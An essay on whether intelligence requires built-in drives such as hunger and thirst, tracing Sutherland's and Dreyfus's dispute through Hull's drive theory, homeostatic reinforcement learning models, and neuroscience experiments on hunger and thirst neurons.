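# Built-in drives as the source of intelligent goals: Sutherland's view and its critics

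## The dispute between Sutherland and Dreyfus

A drive, in psychology, is an inner state such as hunger or thirst that pushes an animal to act until the state changes. Humans use much of their intelligence to serve their drives, but it is less clear whether intelligence depends on drives. The question became practical in the 1950s and 1960s, when researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) began to write programs that solved problems but had no bodily needs.

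In October 1968, the British psychologist N. S. Sutherland wrote in "Machines and Men", an article for *Science Journal*, that survival depends on "genetically building into the human brain a series of drives or goals". He gave hunger, thirst, the sexual drive and the avoidance of pain as obvious examples. He called them all "parochial", because one could imagine "complex information processing systems exhibiting intelligent behavior but totally lacking them". These quotations come from *What Computers Can't Do*, in which the American philosopher Dreyfus (1972) quoted three sentences of Sutherland's article and disagreed with them. Dreyfus answered that bodily needs play a far larger part in human thinking than psychologists and programmers had noticed.

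### The two men and the programs of the time

Sutherland had become known for his experiments on how animals perceive and learn, some of them on octopuses in Naples. Two spells as a visiting professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) strengthened his belief that computer models could help psychology, according to The Independent's *Obituary*. In 1964 he moved to the University of Sussex to found a department of experimental psychology. By the early 1970s Sussex and Edinburgh were the two main centres of AI research in Britain, according to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025).

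Hubert Dreyfus came from phenomenology, the branch of philosophy that tries to describe experience as people live it. He taught at MIT from 1960, alongside AI researchers, and in 1965 wrote a paper for the RAND Corporation that compared their work to alchemy. The researchers' objections helped delay his tenure, according to *In Memoriam* (2017), by Harvard's philosophy department. He eventually got tenure, left for Berkeley in 1968, and turned the paper into his 1972 book. Dreyfus doubted that a digital computer could have a mind, but he granted that someone might build an artificial mind from parts sufficiently like those of a human being.

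Most of these programs worked by search. A programmer gave the program an objective, such as proving a particular theorem or reaching checkmate, along with a set of permitted steps and a test for success. The program then tried sequences of steps until one passed the test. With *n* choices at each of *r* steps, there are *n* to the power *r* possible sequences, so ten choices at each of six steps give a million. Programmers therefore added heuristics, rules of thumb that steer the search towards promising sequences at the risk of missing a solution.

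The objective always came from outside the system. In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the founders of the field, measured a system's intelligence by how well it achieves "stated ends" in the face of difficulties, and somebody has to state those ends. Laboratories in 1968 were already full of systems that pursued an objective without hunger or thirst, so Sutherland hardly needed to imagine one. The open question was whether such a system could be intelligent in the way people are.

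### Two claims and two replies

Sutherland's three sentences contain two claims. The first is that the goals that keep people alive come from drives that heredity builds into the brain. The second is that a system could behave intelligently with none of those drives. A reader can accept either claim and reject the other. Someone might think that evolution gave humans their drives but that no mind could work without something similar. Someone else might think that infants have to learn what they want, and that a machine could behave intelligently without such wants.

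The claim about intelligence in general is also narrower than it looks, because Sutherland removed hunger, thirst, sex and the avoidance of pain, but not goals. A theorem-proving program has none of these drives but still has the goal of proving a theorem.

Dreyfus replied that people's bodily needs, directly or indirectly, give them their sense of the task at hand, and that the task determines which facts matter. He also argued that nobody could list people's needs in advance, because people find out what they need only when something satisfies them.

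Dreyfus presented Sutherland as an example of a long tradition that ignores the part needs play in intelligent behaviour. This is a little unfair, because a psychologist who thinks that some other system could do without thirst may still think that thirst shapes a great deal of human thought. Dreyfus's reply about relevance describes human beings, and it applies to Sutherland's claim about other systems only if nothing else could do for a machine what needs do for a person. The obvious substitute is a list of objectives that a programmer writes into the machine along with the facts. Dreyfus considered this proposal at the start of his chapter, and his reply about listing needs is a large part of his case against it. The two replies therefore depend on each other more than his order of presentation suggests.

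### A thirsty walker

Sutherland wrote "drives or goals" as though the words meant the same thing, and Dreyfus switched freely among the terms needs, concerns and interests. One example is enough to distinguish the main terms. A woman has been walking through dry country since morning and has run out of water.

The walker needs water. A *need* is something whose lack harms an organism or agent, whether or not it feels the lack, so she would need water even if she were too absorbed in conversation to notice.

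Her thirst is a *drive*, an internal state, usually with a bodily need behind it, that pushes her to act until the state changes. Young and Brown's *Drives* similarly describes physiological drives as lasting conditions of the body that arouse, sustain and regulate behaviour. Drive and need usually occur together, but the need depends on what would harm her, while the drive is what is moving her to act.

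Her wish for a drink is a *desire*. It has an object she could name if asked. It can also occur without the need, as when she wanted a second coffee at breakfast although her body already had enough water.

A thirsty woman remembers a well beyond the next hill and works out a route to it. Her *goal*, the state of affairs her behaviour is now organised to bring about, is to be at the well with a full bottle, and the route is her plan. Thirst explains why she has this goal, but her companion, who is not thirsty, may have the same goal because he promised to stay with her.

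The remaining two terms come from engineering and economics. A *reward* is a number that a learning system receives after it acts, indicating how good the latest outcome was. If the walker were a figure in a simulation, her programmer might give her 1 for each drink and 0 for everything else, and over many simulated days she could learn to head for wells.

A *utility function* assigns a number to every possible outcome, including those that never happen. Suppose a drink at the well is worth 10 to the walker, a dry well is worth 0, and the well has a 60 per cent chance of holding water. A spring further off always has water, but the longer walk lowers the value of drinking there to 7. The well is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, less than the spring, so she should go to the spring. Dreyfus used the term more loosely, for any list of objectives with their priorities.

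Satosi Watanabe, a researcher on pattern recognition whom Dreyfus quoted at length, conceded that a machine could easily copy this sort of choice once somebody had fixed the utilities and the probabilities. But he thought a machine could never get at the source of the utilities, which he located in the vague and partly emotional values from which people derive their objectives. Dreyfus thought Watanabe had noticed something real but was wrong to call it "values". If a value is one more property of an object, like its colour or hardness, then a vague value is only a vague number, and a programmer can enter a range in the table instead of a single figure. Dreyfus thought Watanabe's observation was really about the whole situation in which a person meets objects at all.

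### What "parochial" means

Sutherland used "parochial" for drives that belong to one kind of creature and that an intelligent system could lack. Such drives can still be important. Thirst is parochial in this sense, but a human being without it would be in serious danger.

Sutherland made a similar distinction four years later, in comments dated August 1972. They appeared in the same volume as a sceptical review of AI that the applied mathematician James Lighthill had written for Britain's Science Research Council (Lighthill, 1973). Sutherland defended basic research into the mechanisms that can produce intelligent behaviour, and said that basic researchers need not worry whether any organism uses a given mechanism. His example was short-term memory, which in people holds only about seven items. He wrote that they would regard this as an "adventitious limitation", important for understanding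 the human brain but of little importance for the theory of intelligence.

The parallel clarifies his thinking but also opens it to an objection. Removing the seven-item limit lets a system remember more, but removing every drive may leave it with no basis for choosing, unless something else provides one. Hunger is "parochial" whether drives are accidents of human biology, like the memory limit, or local versions of something every intelligent system must have.

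For this reason it helps to ask three separate questions about any drive.

- Is it built in? A built-in drive comes from heredity, or from a designer, and its owner does not have to learn it.
- Is it necessary for intelligence? If so, nothing could be intelligent without it.
- Is it the source of all goals? If so, every goal its owner has goes back to it in the end, however long the chain.

Answering one of these questions does not settle another. Eyelids are built in, but intelligence does not require them. The walker's thirst may be built in too, but it had nothing to do with her setting out that morning to see a ruined chapel. A drive could also be necessary without being built in. Perhaps no system could become intelligent without curiosity, but each would have to acquire it through experience. Even if every human goal did go back to some bodily drive, a machine might get its goals from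 a programmer.

Sutherland held that the survival drives are built in and denied that they are necessary for intelligence. He did not say in the three sentences whether they are the source of all human goals. Dreyfus's position is less clear. He denied that people start life with a "genetic table of needs", but he thought that a general need is present from the start and becomes specific later. He also wrote that people's tasks are linked to goals, and that these goals correspond to their social and individual needs. This comes close to making needs the source of all goals, though he understood needs much more broadly than the drives Sutherland listed.

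### Simon's interrupts

One theory of thinking already allowed for drives before Sutherland's article appeared. In 1963, the psychologist Ulric Neisser had complained that human thinking begins in emotion and never fully separates from it, and that people nearly always act from several motives at once, whereas programs did neither. Simon (1967), in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, agreed that this was true of the programs and that most of them seemed to have a single top-level goal. He tried to show that the theory behind them could still account for emotion and multiple motives.

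Simon started from a mind that does roughly one thing at a time, by running routines made up of smaller routines. In his example, "Walk to the 1400 block" breaks down into walking the length of a block, crossing an intersection, and checking whether one has arrived. Everything the walker does serves the original instruction. A bodily drive can evoke another goal, such as finding water, but that goal waits in a queue until the current task is over.

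Because some needs cannot wait, Simon added an interrupt mechanism. A noticing process runs more or less continuously alongside the main task and can suspend it. Each drive grows stronger the longer its need goes unmet, and usually grows faster when the body stores less of what it needs. When the drive crosses a threshold, its goal becomes urgent and takes over. A sudden noise or an anxious memory can trigger the same mechanism. Simon identified this mechanism with emotion, although he doubted that it would explain what people feel when they listen to music.

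Dreyfus objected to how Simon and his colleague Walter Reitman treated emotion. In their programs, emotion interrupts work on one problem with extraneous matter or a different problem. In people, Dreyfus wrote, emotions and concerns "accompany and guide our cognitive behavior". In Simon's account, thirst stops the walk to the 1400 block, while in Dreyfus's it has already affected what the walker notices, so that the café stands out and the bookshop hardly registers.

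The objection is a fair criticism of Simon's interrupt mechanism, but it is less fair to the rest of his paper. Simon also argued that a goal normally involves several criteria at once. His hungry gentleman wants roast beef that he has obtained legally, to be eaten in a dinner jacket with a knife and fork, and all these conditions affect what he does. A beginner on a bicycle keeps breaking off a conversation to watch the road, but with practice he learns a single routine for talking while keeping his balance, and the interruptions gradually stop. Simon also held that motivation helps determine which aspects of the environment are relevant to an organism when it learns, which is fairly close to Dreyfus's view.

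They disagree about the form a concern takes. In Simon's theory, it becomes a set of criteria against which the system tests its results. Dreyfus thought no table of criteria could work as a concern does, because someone has to make its entries specific in advance and the machine has to consult it at predetermined intervals. He argued that a person's concerns become only as specific as the situation demands and are always active.

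## What a drive is and how it moves behaviour

Sutherland did not say whether drives are the source of all human goals. Clark Hull, a psychologist at Yale, had come close to saying that they are the source of all goals in mammals. In *Principles of Behavior* (1943), Hull proposed that animals learn to do whatever relieves a bodily need, or whatever they have come to associate with that relief. His theory dominated American research on motivation until experiments in the 1950s turned many psychologists against it. Neuroscientists have since rebuilt it in mathematical form, which shows fairly exactly how a drive could lead to behaviour.

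### Homeostasis

Hull based his theory on physiology. In 1929 the American physiologist Walter Cannon described *homeostasis*, the process by which the body keeps quantities such as water, blood sugar and temperature near a set level. The body constantly burns fuel and loses heat and water, so these quantities drift unless something corrects them, and an animal can die if they drift too far.

The simplest homeostatic controls work like a thermostat. A sensor detects that a quantity has moved away from its *set point*, the level the body maintains, and triggers a response that brings it back. When a person gets cold, for example, their muscles shiver, which produces heat. The person does not have to know anything about the world for this to work.

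A shortage of water is harder to correct, because the animal has to go and find some. Keramati and Gutkin (2014) point out in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* that simple models of homeostasis produce only a corrective command such as "go eat". The animal still has to work out where the food is and how to get it. Hull tried to fill this gap with a theory of learning.

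### Hull's formula

In his autobiography, Hull recalled deciding in about 1930 that psychology was a natural science. He expected its main laws to fit into "a moderate number of ordinary equations" (quoted in National Academy of Sciences, 2024).

In Hull's theory, a shortage of something the body needs produces a drive, which makes the animal active. If the drive falls soon after the animal does something, the animal becomes more likely to do it again in the same surroundings. Hull called this acquired tendency *habit strength*.

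In *Behavior Postulates and Corollaries*, a revision of his theory dated November 1949, Hull assumed that newborn animals already have connections between stimuli and responses. He also assumed that, under a given drive, these inborn responses are more likely to end the need than random movements would be. Experiments on very young animals are needed to find out how much of the search for food and water an animal has to learn.

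The core of the theory is a multiplication:

tendency to respond = drive × habit strength

Habit strength runs from 0 to 1 and grows with each rewarded trial, but by less each time. Hull's equation for it is 1 − 10^(−aN), where N is the number of rewarded trials and a is a constant. If a is 0.1, three rewarded runs down an alley give a rat a habit strength of about 0.5, and seven give it about 0.8. The drive values in this table are invented for illustration.

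| Rewarded runs | Habit strength | Drive | Tendency to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 4 | 2.0 |
| 7 | 0.8 | 4 | 3.2 |
| 7 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 7 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

Hull also assumed that an animal responds only when the tendency exceeds a threshold. The rat in the third row knows the way to the food as well as the rat in the second row, but if the threshold is 1, it is not hungry enough to go. Hull multiplied habit by drive because neither produces a response alone. The rat in the last row has just eaten, so it has no tendency to run. A starving rat that has never been in the alley has none either, because it has no habit for its hunger to energise.

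Hull treated drive as something to measure. Using data from a Yale dissertation by H. G. Yamaguchi, he estimated that a rat's hunger drive rises steadily for about three hours after it last ate, levels off, and then climbs again to a peak at about 59 hours. After that the rat weakens, and by about 100 hours its drive has fallen to the threshold for responding. The rat needs food more at 100 hours than at 59, so even in Hull's figures the strength of the drive is a poor guide to how much the rat needs food.

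In the 1949 revision, Hull also proposed that an animal learns when the nerve signals characteristic of a need decrease, even if the need itself has not yet shrunk. This made the theory easier to defend, because a meal takes a long time to reach the tissues, while a nerve signal can change in seconds. He added separate multipliers to the formula for the amount of food on offer (called incentive), the delay before the reward, and the strength of the signal that prompts the response.

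Kenneth Spence, Hull's collaborator, thought that incentive should be added to drive before multiplying by habit strength. The University of Texas at El Paso's *Kenneth Spence* gives his formula for the tendency to respond as H × (D + K) − I, where H is habit strength, D is drive, K is incentive and I is inhibition. Suppose a well-fed rat has a habit strength of 0.8, a drive of 0 and an incentive of 2. Its tendency to run is 0 in Hull's formula, but 1.6 in Spence's before subtracting inhibition. In Spence's theory, a rat that isn't hungry will still run to a good enough meal, just as people often eat pudding when they aren't hungry. An attractive object could therefore motivate an animal without a deficit, although Hull had made deficits the basis of motivation.

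### Rats that worked for saccharin

If Hull was right, nothing can reward an animal unless it reduces a drive or the animal has learned to associate it with something that does. In 1950 Fred Sheffield and Thornton Roby tested this with saccharin, which tastes sweet but provides no calories because it passes through the body chemically unchanged. Their hungry rats drank more saccharin solution than water and learned to run through a maze to reach it. Drinking it left the rats just as short of food, so it is hard to see which drive the saccharin had reduced.

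Hull's defenders could answer that sweetness was an acquired reward. Almost everything sweet a rat meets, starting with its mother's milk, also feeds it, and Hull's theory allowed a neutral signal to become rewarding after regularly accompanying a fall in drive. But an acquired reward should fade if the signal keeps arriving without food. Later experimenters trained rats to run for dry pellets of saccharin and clay, which also ruled out the water in the solution as the real reward. The rats showed no sign of giving up after 250 trials. Other rats had access to saccharin for 165 days in a row, and their preference for it did not decline.

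The defenders had a stronger case when they argued that calories can teach an animal something that taste cannot. Sclafani (2016), in *Ingestive Classics*, describes an experiment that Garvin Holman published in 1968. Holman let hungry rats drink a flavoured saccharin solution for five minutes and then immediately pumped liquid food into their stomachs. The rats came to prefer that flavour, although they had never tasted the food. Beeler, McCutcheon and colleagues (2012), in *Taste uncoupled from nutrition fails to sustain the reinforcing properties of food*, compared saccharin with sucrose, which has both sweetness and calories. Taste alone produced a preference and made the animals consume more, but it was a much weaker reward, and the animals did not work harder for saccharin over time as they did for sucrose. Animals therefore learn what to seek from relieving a deficit, but also from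 taste.

Paul Thomas Young, an American psychologist who spent most of his career studying what rats like to eat, took the more radical view that animals learn to seek foods "which they like rather than foods which they need" (quoted in Berridge, 2014, *P. T. Young and the Hedonic Control of Eating*). He thought that a need affects eating mainly by changing what the animal likes, and that even this change may not appear in its behaviour.

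One of Young's experiments shows how indirectly a drive can influence behaviour. Rats normally prefer sugar to casein, a milk protein. Young fed a group of rats a diet so low in protein that they became ill, then offered them the two foods in the apparatus they were used to. They still took the sugar. When he put the same foods at the two ends of an unfamiliar Y-shaped maze, the rats quickly came to prefer the casein. In the familiar test, their old habit had hidden the change in what they liked. This fits Hull's ideas that habits persist and that needs help to form new ones, but it fits badly with any theory in which a need simply sends an animal towards whatever would meet it.

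### Monkeys with a puzzle and rats with a lever

Harry Harlow, a psychologist at the University of Wisconsin, reported an even more awkward result in 1950. He gave two rhesus monkeys a mechanical puzzle with six fastenings. They learned to open it even though doing so brought them no food, water or other reward. Harlow then kept reassembling the puzzle during a ten-hour session, and the monkeys were still working on it at the end.

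The obvious reply was to add another drive. Harlow wrote of a drive to manipulate things, and by the mid-1950s other experimenters were writing about an "exploratory drive". But Hull could measure hunger by counting the hours since a rat's last meal, without looking at whether it ran for food, while the only evidence for a drive to manipulate latches was that monkeys manipulated latches. Theorists who add a drive for each thing animals like doing keep the word "drive" but give up Hull's claim that motivation comes from bodily deficits, and curiosity may need a separate explanation.

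At McGill University in Montreal, James Olds was working with a rat that had an electrode in its brain. The rat could move freely around an open area, and Olds used a hand-held button to give it quarter-second bursts of current. He noticed that it kept returning to the place where it had received the last burst (National Academy of Sciences, 2024).

Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, reported an experiment in which rats could press a lever to send a brief electrical pulse to their septal area, a region deep in the front of the brain. The experimenters compared periods when the lever worked with periods when it did nothing. According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, the rats would press again and again for the pulse alone. They were not correcting any shortage, and there was nothing to eat or drink.

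Olds later wrote that the discovery had caused "at least a minor revolution" in the theory of reward. Hull's theory mainly explained behaviour as escape from an uncomfortable state, but Olds's rats were working to switch on electrical stimulation of their brains.

The psychologist J. A. Deutsch proposed an explanation that still included drive. He suggested that the current excites two systems at once, one that motivates the rat to press and another that rewards it for having pressed. Each pulse would then create the drive that leads to the next press. Deutsch may well be right, but Hull's account of where drives come from still fails here, because this drive comes from the electrode and does not correspond to anything the body lacks.

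### Drive as a distance

Keramati and Gutkin returned to Hull's idea with a tool he did not have, *reinforcement learning*. In this branch of computer science, a program tries out actions and gradually learns which ones earn the highest total reward over time. Usually a programmer decides what earns a reward, but an animal has no programmer, and defining reward as whatever animals seek doesn't explain why they seek it. Keramati and Gutkin proposed to define reward by what happens inside the body.

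In one model, the state of the body is a point in a space with one dimension for each quantity the body regulates. The set points for those quantities define a second point, the ideal state. Drive is the distance between the two points, and the reward for an outcome is how much it shortens that distance.

Suppose, for example, that the set points for food and water are both 10, and an animal has 6 units of food and 9 of water. It is 4 units short of food and 1 unit short of water. By Pythagoras's theorem, the straight-line distance from its present state to the ideal state is √(4² + 1²), or about 4.12. The animal then eats 3 units of food, which gives it 9 units of each. The distance is now √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41, so the reward for the meal is 4.12 − 1.41 = 2.71.

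Now suppose the animal starts with 10 units of food and 9 of water, so its drive is only 1. The same meal takes it to 13 units of food, 3 more than it should have, and its drive rises to √(3² + 1²), or about 3.16. The reward is 1 − 3.16 = −2.16, which makes the meal a punishment. The reward differs from the previous case only because the animal started in a different state.

Because drive is measured as a distance, a deficit in one need also reduces the reward for meeting another. If the animal starts with 6 units of food but only 4 of water, its drive is about 7.21. The 3-unit meal lowers this to 6.08, a reward of 1.13, which is less than half the reward for the same meal when the animal had nearly enough water. Keramati and Gutkin cite experiments in which one deficit suppressed the appetite for something else. For instance, hungry animals lose interest in sex.

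The straight-line distance is the simplest case. The general formula raises the deviation on each dimension to a power *n*, sums the results, and takes the *m*th root of the sum to get the drive. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, note that this gives the straight-line distance when *n* and *m* are both 2. Keramati and Gutkin mostly assume that *n* is larger than *m* and both are larger than 1, because this gives large deviations disproportionate weight.

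With *n* = 4 and *m* = 2, for example, the drive from a single deficit is the square of the deficit. A 3-unit meal is worth 4² − 1² = 15 to an animal 4 units short, and 6² − 3² = 27 to one 6 units short. The same food is worth more to the hungrier animal, as one would expect.

The same assumption makes the animal cautious. Suppose an animal 4 units short of food can choose between a certain meal of 2 units and a gamble with an even chance of 4 units or nothing. The certain meal is worth 4² − 2² = 12. The gamble is worth either 16 or 0, which averages 8, so the animal should take the certain meal even though both options offer 2 units of food on average.

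Keramati and Gutkin show that for very small meals, the reward is roughly the size of the meal times a number that depends on how deprived the animal is. Hull's 1949 formula similarly multiplied drive by the amount of food. The two rules differ for large meals, because simple multiplication always makes a larger meal worth more, while under the distance rule the reward peaks when a meal brings the animal to its set point and falls for larger meals.

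### Why seeking reward keeps the body stable

Keramati and Gutkin's main result is that an animal which maximises this kind of reward also keeps its body as close as possible to its set points over time. Their proof holds only if the animal *discounts* future rewards, meaning that it values a reward less the longer it has to wait for it.

For example, an animal with a drive of 4 might have two routes to the set point. On the direct route, its drive falls to 1 and then to 0, giving rewards of 3 and 1. On the detour, its drive rises to 6 before falling to 0, giving rewards of −2 and 6. The rewards on each route add up to 4, so an animal that did not discount future rewards would have no reason to prefer the direct route, even if a drive of 6 put its life at risk.

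Suppose instead that each reward counts for 90 per cent as much as it would have one step earlier. The direct route is now worth 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 3.9 and the detour −2 + 0.9 × 6 = 3.4. The general rule for any route that ends at the set point is

total discounted reward = starting drive − (1 − γ) × total discounted drive

where γ is the discount factor, 0.9 in this case. The animal cannot change its starting drive. It can only increase its total reward by reducing the drive it goes through on the way, so the route with the most reward is also the route with the least deviation.

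Keramati and Gutkin suggest that this may explain why animals discount the future. The argument is weaker than it looks, because discounting is only necessary for an animal whose reward is the change in its drive. An animal that minimised the drive itself would prefer the direct route without discounting, because its drive after each step would add up to 1 on that route and 6 on the indirect one. The proof also describes a perfect learner, so it cannot show that real animals learn in this way. But it does show that the definition of reward is coherent, and *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025), a paper on the mathematics of learning programs, derives the same reward from a more general theory of optimisation.

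An animal also has to learn which states are dangerous without dying in the process. Keramati and Gutkin simulated 100,000 learners that started 30 units from the set point with no information about which actions would help. Learners moved one step up or down on each trial, and each step away from the set point brought a small punishment that made another such step less likely. Over 1,500 trials the average learner settled at the set point, and none got further than 61 units away, about twice the starting distance. Whether they would all have survived depends on what distance is assumed to be fatal.

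### Which of Hull's problems this solves

Hull's theory had trouble explaining why animals act before they have a deficit. Keramati and Gutkin discuss an experiment in which animals received a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, just after a signal. On the first day their temperature dropped sharply. Over eight days the drop gradually disappeared, because the animals had learned to start warming up at the signal. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the signal without the ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal.

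When the signal came, these animals had no deficit to correct, and warming up moved them away from their set point. A simulated learner that counts future rewards does the same, because a small deviation now prevents a larger one an hour later. Yoshida and colleagues apply this reasoning to fever, where a higher temperature for a few days may help the body clear an infection and return to normal sooner.

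Another problem for the theory was that food injected into a vein relieves hunger but does not work as a reward. Water has a similar effect when it goes directly into the stomach, as David McFarland found in an experiment published in 1969. He trained thirsty birds to peck a green key for water and then disconnected the key. A new yellow key gave one group water in the mouth and the other group the same amount through a tube into the stomach. The first group soon switched to the yellow key and pecked it until they were no longer thirsty, but the second group never switched.

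Keramati and Gutkin propose that the brain estimates from taste and smell how much a mouthful will reduce the drive, and uses that estimate as the reward instead of waiting for digestion. Water delivered through a tube isn't tasted, so the estimate is zero. This also explains Holman's rats, which tasted a flavour shortly before the food reached their stomachs and could learn to connect the two.

On this account, saccharin is rewarding because its sweetness leads the brain to expect calories that never come. A rat that learned from its mistakes should eventually correct this estimate, but the rats that had saccharin for 165 days kept their preference for it. The estimate must therefore be at least partly inborn, a possibility that Keramati and Gutkin allow. To explain why people overeat very tasty food, they also add a bonus to the reward that does not depend on drive. This lets them reproduce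 overeating in a simulation, but it also brings them closer to Young's view that liking can motivate an animal when need does not.

Hull's 1949 postulates included a rule for how money, or a light that predicts food, becomes rewarding, so Keramati and Gutkin undersell him when they also say that he could not explain this. Reinforcement learning adds a mechanism. The learner compares the reward it expected with the reward it got and uses the difference to revise the value of whatever came earlier, so value passes back step by step from the food to the light.

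Harlow's monkeys remain a problem for this theory. Keramati and Gutkin say it covers only rewards for which the body has a regulatory system, and they leave novelty and company for later work. They also do not apply it to Olds and Milner's rats. The current might have imitated the signal for a fall in drive when no drive had fallen, but this would need separate evidence.

Later researchers have tried to extend the theory. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* applies it to how animals eat over long periods. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) applies it to pairs of simulated agents, and in one version each agent can observe its partner's internal state as well as its own. Engineers have also tried the same definition of reward in robots.

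Yoshida and colleagues describe a proposal that people treat a financial target as a set point, so that earning money reduces a kind of drive. They also cite recent evidence that a circuit in the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, regulates mice's contact with other mice in a similar way to the regulation of eating and drinking. The mouse case is more convincing because researchers can measure the circuit as well as the behaviour they want to explain, just as Hull could measure hours without food. A person can choose a financial target and drop it the next day, and if any target can count as a set point, the theory has the same weakness as proposing a drive to open latches.

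### What hunger and thirst neurons teach

Hull assumed that drive is unpleasant and that animals learn from its relief. For decades nobody could test this directly, because depriving an animal of food changes its whole body. Betley, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal*, avoided this problem by controlling particular brain cells in mice. AGRP neurons, a small group in the hypothalamus, become more active when an animal is short of energy. Other researchers had already shown that switching them on makes a well-fed mouse eat within minutes.

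In the first experiment, well-fed mice ate two calorie-free gels with different flavours. The researchers used light to activate the AGRP neurons while the mice ate one gel, but not while they ate the other. Afterwards the mice liked the flavour they had eaten during the stimulation less than before. In the reverse experiment, the researchers kept mice hungry, at 85 to 90 per cent of their normal weight, and used a drug to silence the neurons while the mice ate one of the flavours. These mice came to prefer that flavour, although the gel had not fed them.

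Mice learned to prefer or avoid places just as they did flavours. Hungry mice spent more time on the side of a box where the researchers had silenced their AGRP neurons, even though they had never found food there. Well-fed mice did not, presumably because they had little hunger to relieve. In another test, the researchers used light to activate these neurons in well-fed mice whenever the mice entered one side of the box. Over seven sessions the mice began to avoid that side, and they kept avoiding it after the researchers stopped using the light.

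Betley and colleagues then did the same with thirst by activating cells in the subfornical organ, a part of the brain that helps control drinking. These mice drank more water but did not eat more food. They too avoided the side of the box where the researchers activated these cells.

This looks very much like Hull's theory, but one result does not fit. If relief from a drive strengthens whatever the animal has just done, a mouse should learn to press a lever that turns its hunger off. Betley and colleagues tested this in well-fed mice whose hunger neurons they had switched on and in hungry mice whose hunger neurons the lever would silence. Neither group learned to press the lever, although mice did learn where hunger was weaker and which flavours went with relief. The researchers concluded that the signal is only mildly unpleasant, unlike an electric shock.

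They had more success with a lever that delivered food. Well-fed mice with active AGRP neurons at first pressed it about as much as hungry mice did. Because the light stayed on, eating could not quieten the neurons, and the mice gradually stopped working for the food over 15 sessions. They still ate as much as ever when the food was free. They had apparently learned that the food was not worth the effort, since it no longer brought relief.

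The researchers also recorded from AGRP neurons in hungry mice as they ate normally. In 106 of 110 neurons, activity fell when the mice received food, and it started to fall before they took a bite. A block of wood produced only a brief dip, which ended when the mice touched it. So the hunger signal drops when the mice expect food, long before digestion corrects the deficit. Keramati and Gutkin's account of taste requires roughly this, except that the mice's estimate begins even earlier, at the sight of food.

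*Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding* points out that these neurons stay quiet for the rest of the meal after the early drop, so it is not obvious why the mouse keeps eating. If hunger were only an unpleasant feeling to escape, the mouse could stop as soon as it saw the food. The paper proposes that the neurons leave behind a long-lasting signal that continues to promote eating after they fall silent.

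Another experiment based on the same idea had the opposite result from Betley's. In *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, researchers activated AGRP neurons in mice before offering food, but not during the meal. The mice came to prefer the flavour that followed the activation, and after a single trial they would overeat that food. Here hunger seems to have made food more attractive, which is closer to Spence's incentive than to Hull's relief. This fits experiments from the 1960s, in which Olds and a colleague found places in another part of the hypothalamus where an electric current made rats eat and also acted as a reward.

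The two AGRP results may be compatible. *Obesity*, a 2021 review, calls the question controversial and suggests that active hunger neurons may be unpleasant when there is no food around and rewarding when there is. Thirst may work differently. *The forebrain thirst circuit drives drinking through negative reinforcement* notes that Betley and colleagues had shown that mice dislike having their thirst neurons switched on, but not that they drink to quieten them. The paper argues that relief motivates drinking. If that is right, hunger and thirst both protect a set point but motivate an animal in slightly different ways, and Sutherland's short list of drives may cover more than one kind of mechanism.

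## Whether an intelligent system could lack drives

Sutherland thought that an intelligent system could do without hunger and the other survival drives. This claim, called *separability*, is hard to judge by introspection because everyone who has thought about it has had a body that needs food.

### Sutherland's argument

Sutherland did not spell out an argument in the three sentences that Dreyfus quoted, but his wording implies one.

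1. A system is intelligent because of the way it processes information.
2. Drives give a system ends to pursue, and are not part of the processing.
3. A system could therefore process information intelligently without having any drives.

In computer programs, the goal seems clearly separate from the processing that pursues it. A chess program has a search procedure and code that scores each position as good or bad. If a programmer reverses the scores, the program will use the same search procedure to look for the fastest way to lose.

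Dreyfus denied that people work like this. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Charles Taylor, in which a man betting on a horse race reads in the obituaries that a jockey's mother died yesterday. The man knows this jockey is easily upset, so he bets against the form. He notices the obituary because he wants to pick a winner. Taylor thought that a machine would retrieve the death along with every other fact about the jockey, such as his second cousin's election as dogcatcher, and have to work out each one's consequences. If what people want determines what they notice, taking away their wants also damages their processing.

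The want in this example is to win a bet. The example may show that intelligence needs some concern or other, but not that it needs hunger or pain.

Sutherland's conclusion also has a weak reading, that an intelligent system could lack any one of the drives on his list, and a strong reading, that it could lack all of them at once. The strong reading does not follow from the weak one, just as a person can live without any particular food, such as bread or rice, but not without food altogether. Sutherland meant the strong reading, since he wrote of systems "totally lacking" these drives.

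He also wrote only that "one could imagine" such systems. Nobody knows how to produce a woman who speaks perfect Finnish without ever having heard or read a word of it, though she is easy to imagine. Similarly, a mind might be able to work without drives but not to develop without them. Adults who have lost a drive provide little evidence about whether a mind can develop without drives, because they had the drive while growing up.

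### People who lack a single drive

In 2006 the geneticist James Cox and his colleagues described in *Nature* six people, from three families in northern Pakistan, who had never felt pain anywhere in their bodies. The researchers had first heard of a ten-year-old boy who performed in the street by putting knives through his arms and walking on burning coals. He died before he was fourteen, after jumping off a roof. The six people they later studied could feel touch, warmth and pressure. All of them had injured their lips or tongue by biting them in early childhood, and two had lost the front third of the tongue.

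The children's parents, teachers and doctors considered them normally intelligent. The older children had worked out which events ought to hurt, and would act as if they were in pain after a football tackle. This is weaker evidence than test scores, but so many adults would probably have noticed a serious intellectual disability.

Another inherited form of insensitivity to pain does often come with intellectual disability. It is caused by a fault in a gene that many kinds of nerve cell need to develop, and it also stops people sweating, so they can suffer dangerous fevers. The faulty gene or the fevers could affect the brain directly, so these patients' disability does not show that children need pain to become intelligent.

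Intelligence also does not depend on any single one of the other drives on Sutherland's list. Children can be very clever years before they have an adult sexual drive. Some patients lose their thirst after damage to the hypothalamus, and their doctors tell them to drink a fixed amount every day. They can get the water they need by using a measuring jug and a timetable instead of relying on thirst.

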